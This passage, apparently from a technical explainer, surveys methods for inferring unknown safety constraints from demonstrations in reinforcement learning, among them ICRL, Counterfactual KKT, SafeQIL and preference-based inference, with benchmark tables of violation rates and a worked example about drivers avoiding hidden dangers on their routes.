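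Agents trained with ICRL performed as well as the demonstrators, and so did agents trained with a simpler method that used a GAIL-style discriminator to add a penalty to the known reward. The results differed when the researchers transferred the constraints learned from a four-legged robot to a different robot, and to the same robot with two legs disabled. Agents using ICRL's constraints again matched the demonstrators. Agents using the simpler method's penalties never broke the rule, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored the rule, apparently because the penalties forbade too much.

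### How often learned policies break the rule

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of tests for these methods. Five use simulated robots that must stay on one side of a line. Two use a highway simulator based on recordings of real traffic; one limits speed to 40 metres per second, and the other requires a gap of at least 20 metres. The rules that human drivers follow are unknown, so Liu and colleagues trained artificial agents with the true constraint and used only the runs that obeyed it as demonstrations.

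The paper compared four methods. The first trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the learner's runs and treats its output as the constraint. The second adds a GAIL-style penalty to the reward, and the third is ICRL. The fourth, the paper's own variational method, learns a range of plausible constraints instead of a single one. The table gives the percentage of 100 test runs in which the learned policy broke the true constraint.

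| Test | Classifier | GAIL-style penalty | ICRL | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 47% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 58% | 100% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 84% | 42% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 33% | 14% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 33% | 19% | 41% | 31% |

The GAIL-style penalty had the lowest violation rate, or tied for it, on six of the seven tests. But its average rewards on the highway were much lower, at −19.3 and −17.0, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for the variational method. No method was reliably safe. Even the method that best kept a 20-metre gap violated it in 19% of runs, although every demonstration had kept it.

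These tests also cover only tempting dangers. Liu and colleagues set the limits so that an agent unaware of them would tend to break them for extra reward. This makes sense for a benchmark, since a rule that no agent would break cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones, but the violation rates don't show how methods handle dangers like the farm track.

In a further experiment, 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the rule. The learned policies committed more violations as this share rose. ICRL was the most robust method, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. Moderate noise in the robots' movements did little harm, and sometimes reduced violations by making the learned constraints stricter.

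Part of the problem is that ICRL judges a trajectory as a whole, by multiplying the network's outputs for each step. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out that this can err in both directions. If 100 steps each score 0.99, the total is only 0.37, so an ordinary long trip can look unsafe. But a step with an output of 0.5, midway between safe and unsafe, reduces the trajectory's score by the same factor as losing 0.69 units of reward, so a shortcut through that step still raises the score if it gains more reward than that.

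### Learning the rule without breaking it

ICRL has to run its policy many times during training, before it has learned what to avoid. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but a real robot could do damage. ICSDICE, which Quan and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from a fixed dataset instead. It still needs someone to have collected examples of high-reward behaviour that may break the rule.

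*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes this requirement by simulating the unsafe behaviour. Its method, Counterfactual KKT, first trains a model of the robot's movements on the safe demonstrations. It then randomly changes the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and uses the model to predict the result. If the changed version would have earned more reward than the original, including the estimated value of the state where it ends, the method treats it as an example of breaking the rule.

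This is a proof by contradiction. Assume the demonstrator's trajectory is the best one allowed, and an alternative would earn more reward. If the alternative were allowed, the demonstrator's trajectory would not be the best, so the alternative must break a constraint somewhere.

The other part of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe an optimum under constraints. At such a point, constraints block any change that would increase the reward. A robot that runs up to an invisible line and stops reveals the line's position, because nothing in the reward explains why it stopped. In *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, Papadimitriou and Li (2023) had inferred constraints by minimising the violation of these conditions.

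Zhang, Chou and Chiu specified that the rule was a line, so the learner had to estimate only its position. It needed only one demonstration to place the half-cheetah's line at −2.98, close to the true position of −3. For the ant, the estimate was −2.05, which is too strict but safe. ICSDICE put the ant's line at −3.99, which would let the robot go almost a full unit too far.

They also tested Counterfactual KKT without specifying the form of the rule. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true unsafe areas, divided by the total area they covered together, averaged 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. In the maze with a disk-shaped obstacle, a planner using the map inferred by Counterfactual KKT spent 8% of its time in the forbidden area, compared with 14% for ICSDICE. On five simulated robots, Counterfactual KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97%. For one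 version of the ant robot, the average fell from 82 violating steps per thousand to 15, and the robot also earned more reward. Counterfactual KKT learned the constraint from 50,000 safe steps, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps from policies that might break the rule.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu acknowledge that the proof's assumptions will not hold exactly in practice. A soft-optimal driver with a weight of −1 takes the 3 km route on 24.5% of trips even if nothing is wrong with the 2 km route, and under the proof's argument each of those trips would count as evidence of a rule. The method also requires a known reward, and it keeps only alternatives that would earn more, so it too misses dangers that offer no extra reward.

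Another option is to learn safe behaviour without inferring a constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, maximise the known reward while limiting how far the policy may diverge from the demonstrations. Their 2026 method, SafeQIL, uses a discriminator to estimate whether a state resembles the demonstrated ones. In unfamiliar states, the learner receives a penalty instead of the task reward, and the method caps the estimated value of its actions at that of a similar demonstrated state. Actions that lead back to familiar states can still have a high value, which encourages the learner to return to them. SafeQIL trains by acting in the environment, so it does not avoid unsafe steps while learning.

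They compared it with other methods on four simulated tasks. For each task, people recorded 40 demonstrations with a keyboard. The table gives the average safety cost per run, followed by the average reward. They ran ICRL with two groups of settings, and the table shows the results for the group with the lower safety cost.

| Task | SafeQIL | ICRL | Variational | GAIL | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
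| Reach a goal | 34 / 5.3 | 43 / −0.5 | 63 / 21.9 | 45 / 7.2 | 49 / 27.5 |
| Circle within limits | 29 / 27.1 | 34 / 8.2 | 5 / 26.3 | 34 / 11.9 | 392 / 58.8 |
| Press buttons | 70 / −3.8 | 146 / −15.8 | 35 / −14.1 | 98 / 0.1 | 299 / 19.5 |
| Push a box | 57 / −0.6 | 179 / 1.2 | 56 / −9.1 | 88 / 0.8 | 245 / 1.5 |

The human demonstrators had a safety cost of zero on every task, and no method came close to that on all four. Only SafeQIL was clearly safer than the reward-only agent on all four tasks without its reward collapsing, but it failed to earn a positive reward on two of them. Each method had only three training runs, so some averages are very uncertain. For example, SafeQIL's average cost on the button task is 70, with a standard deviation of 73.

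### Asking people which trips are safe

People can also say directly which trajectories they consider dangerous. The Bradley–Terry model, which is usually used to learn from comparisons, gives each trajectory a cost and makes the probability of preferring one trajectory over another depend on the difference between their costs. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, found that this model tends to underestimate danger when the rule limits the average cost.

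Comparisons show which trip is worse but only weakly indicate by how much. Suppose 90 trips out of 100 have a cost of zero and the other 10 have a cost of 500 each, because one collision leads to more. The average cost is 50. A model that ranks every trip correctly but assigns the bad ones a cost of 100 estimates the average at 10. If the limit on average cost is 20, the policy will pass even though its true average is 50.

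Li and colleagues also collect a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each trajectory, and require the cost of an unsafe one to exceed the limit by a margin they call a dead zone. This margin stretches the upper end of the estimated costs, and the learner adjusts the margin's size during training to match the share of trajectories that people label unsafe.

The average cost stayed below the limit on all six simulated robot tasks, but with the standard Bradley–Terry model it exceeded the limit on five. On a navigation task with a limit of 20, the cost was 18.5, compared with 27.0 for the standard model, and the rewards were nearly equal. The margin needs tuning, because too large a margin made the policy overcautious. The experiments also assumed that the labels contained no mistakes.

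Such labels could reveal the danger of the farm track only if people see a trip that uses it. This method takes its new trajectories from the learner's own policy, so people do not judge dangers that the policy never approaches.

### Whether constraints need their own algorithm

All the likelihood-based methods above start from a known reward. Anwar and colleagues defend this by arguing that the task is often easy to describe, while the things to avoid along the way are not. Liu and colleagues give the more technical reason that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations.

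The hundred drivers show how the two interact when the learner has to fit both:

| Weight per kilometre | 2 km route | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1, fixed | allowed | −1.708 |
| +0.466, fitted | allowed | −1.030 |
| −1, fixed | forbidden | −0.613 |
| −0.847, fitted | forbidden | −0.611 |

Fitting only the reward makes drivers appear to prefer long routes, as in the hidden-cost example. Fitting the reward and the constraint together corrects the sign of the distance weight and raises the log-likelihood from −1.030 to −0.611 per trip, or by 42 nats over the hundred trips. The data clearly favour a constraint here, because no weight on distance can explain why drivers avoid the shortest route but prefer 3 km to 4 km.

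The evidence is weaker when the forbidden route is also unattractive. Suppose 15 of 20 drivers take the 2 km route, five take the 3 km route and none takes the 4 km route. If the model forbids the 4 km route, the best-fitting weight on distance is −1.10. If it allows all three routes, the weight is −1.51 and the total log-likelihood is only 1.1 nats lower, because exaggerating the drivers' dislike of distance reproduces most of the constraint's effect.

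A large enough penalty can also fit the data almost as well as a constraint. If the reward has a separate term for the railway crossing, a penalty of 10 gives the hundred drivers' trips a log-likelihood within 0.01 nats of that under an outright ban. The two differ only when the crossing would save more distance than on any recorded trip. With a reward of −0.847 per kilometre, a planner with the penalty will use the crossing if it saves more than about 12 km, which the ban would never allow.

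In 2024, Hugessen and colleagues argued that ordinary IRL is enough for inferring constraints, and the algebra supports this. Multiplying a trajectory's exponentiated reward by $\zeta_\theta$ at each step is the same as adding $\log\zeta_\theta$ to the reward at each step, so ICRL's neural constraint is an extra reward that is never positive. Methods that learn a cost $c$ usually train the policy to maximise $r - \lambda c$, adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ until the policy respects the limit. If the learner can represent any positive multiple of $c$, ordinary IRL can learn $\lambda c$ as a single term subtracted from the known reward $r$.

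Constraint inference differs from IRL mainly in assuming that the learner knows the task reward and that whatever it adds to that reward can only discourage behaviour. The experiments mostly support this view. The GAIL-style penalty did as well as ICRL on the robots that gave the demonstrations, and broke fewer rules than ICRL in most of Liu and colleagues' tests. In the later comparison by Papadopoulos and Vouros, even plain GAIL, which doesn't use the known reward, was about as safe as ICRL on two tasks and much safer on the other two. The strongest evidence for a dedicated method is the transfer test, where only ICRL's constraints were useful to new robots. But that could be due to ICRL's penalty for forbidding too much, which ordinary IRL could also use.

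### Several tasks with the same rules

If the reward is uncertain, demonstrations of different tasks can help separate it from the constraints. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They note that learning from one task typically produces constraints that forbid everything the expert did not do. Combining tasks narrows these constraints, because the expert does many harmless things in one task that there was no reason to do in another. They confirmed the approach in simulated control tasks.

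A second set of trips would also have shown that the drivers do not prefer long routes. Suppose the same drivers travel to another part of town, where the routes are 2, 3 and 4 km long and there is no railway, and they choose among these routes in the usual proportions. A weight of +0.466 predicts that only 19.5% will take the shortest route, and it fits these trips about 0.6 nats per trip worse than a weight of −1. A single reward can then explain both sets of trips only if it penalizes something about the 2 km route in the first set.

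More tasks can reveal more dangers too. The unguarded track is the shortest route to the farm, so if the records include deliveries there and the drivers go the long way round every time, that is strong evidence that they are avoiding the track. On other tasks, they would have been unlikely to take it anyway. But if the drivers on every task are unaware of a safe road, more tasks will add to the evidence for forbidding it, and the list will still omit any danger that drivers had no reason to risk on the recorded tasks.
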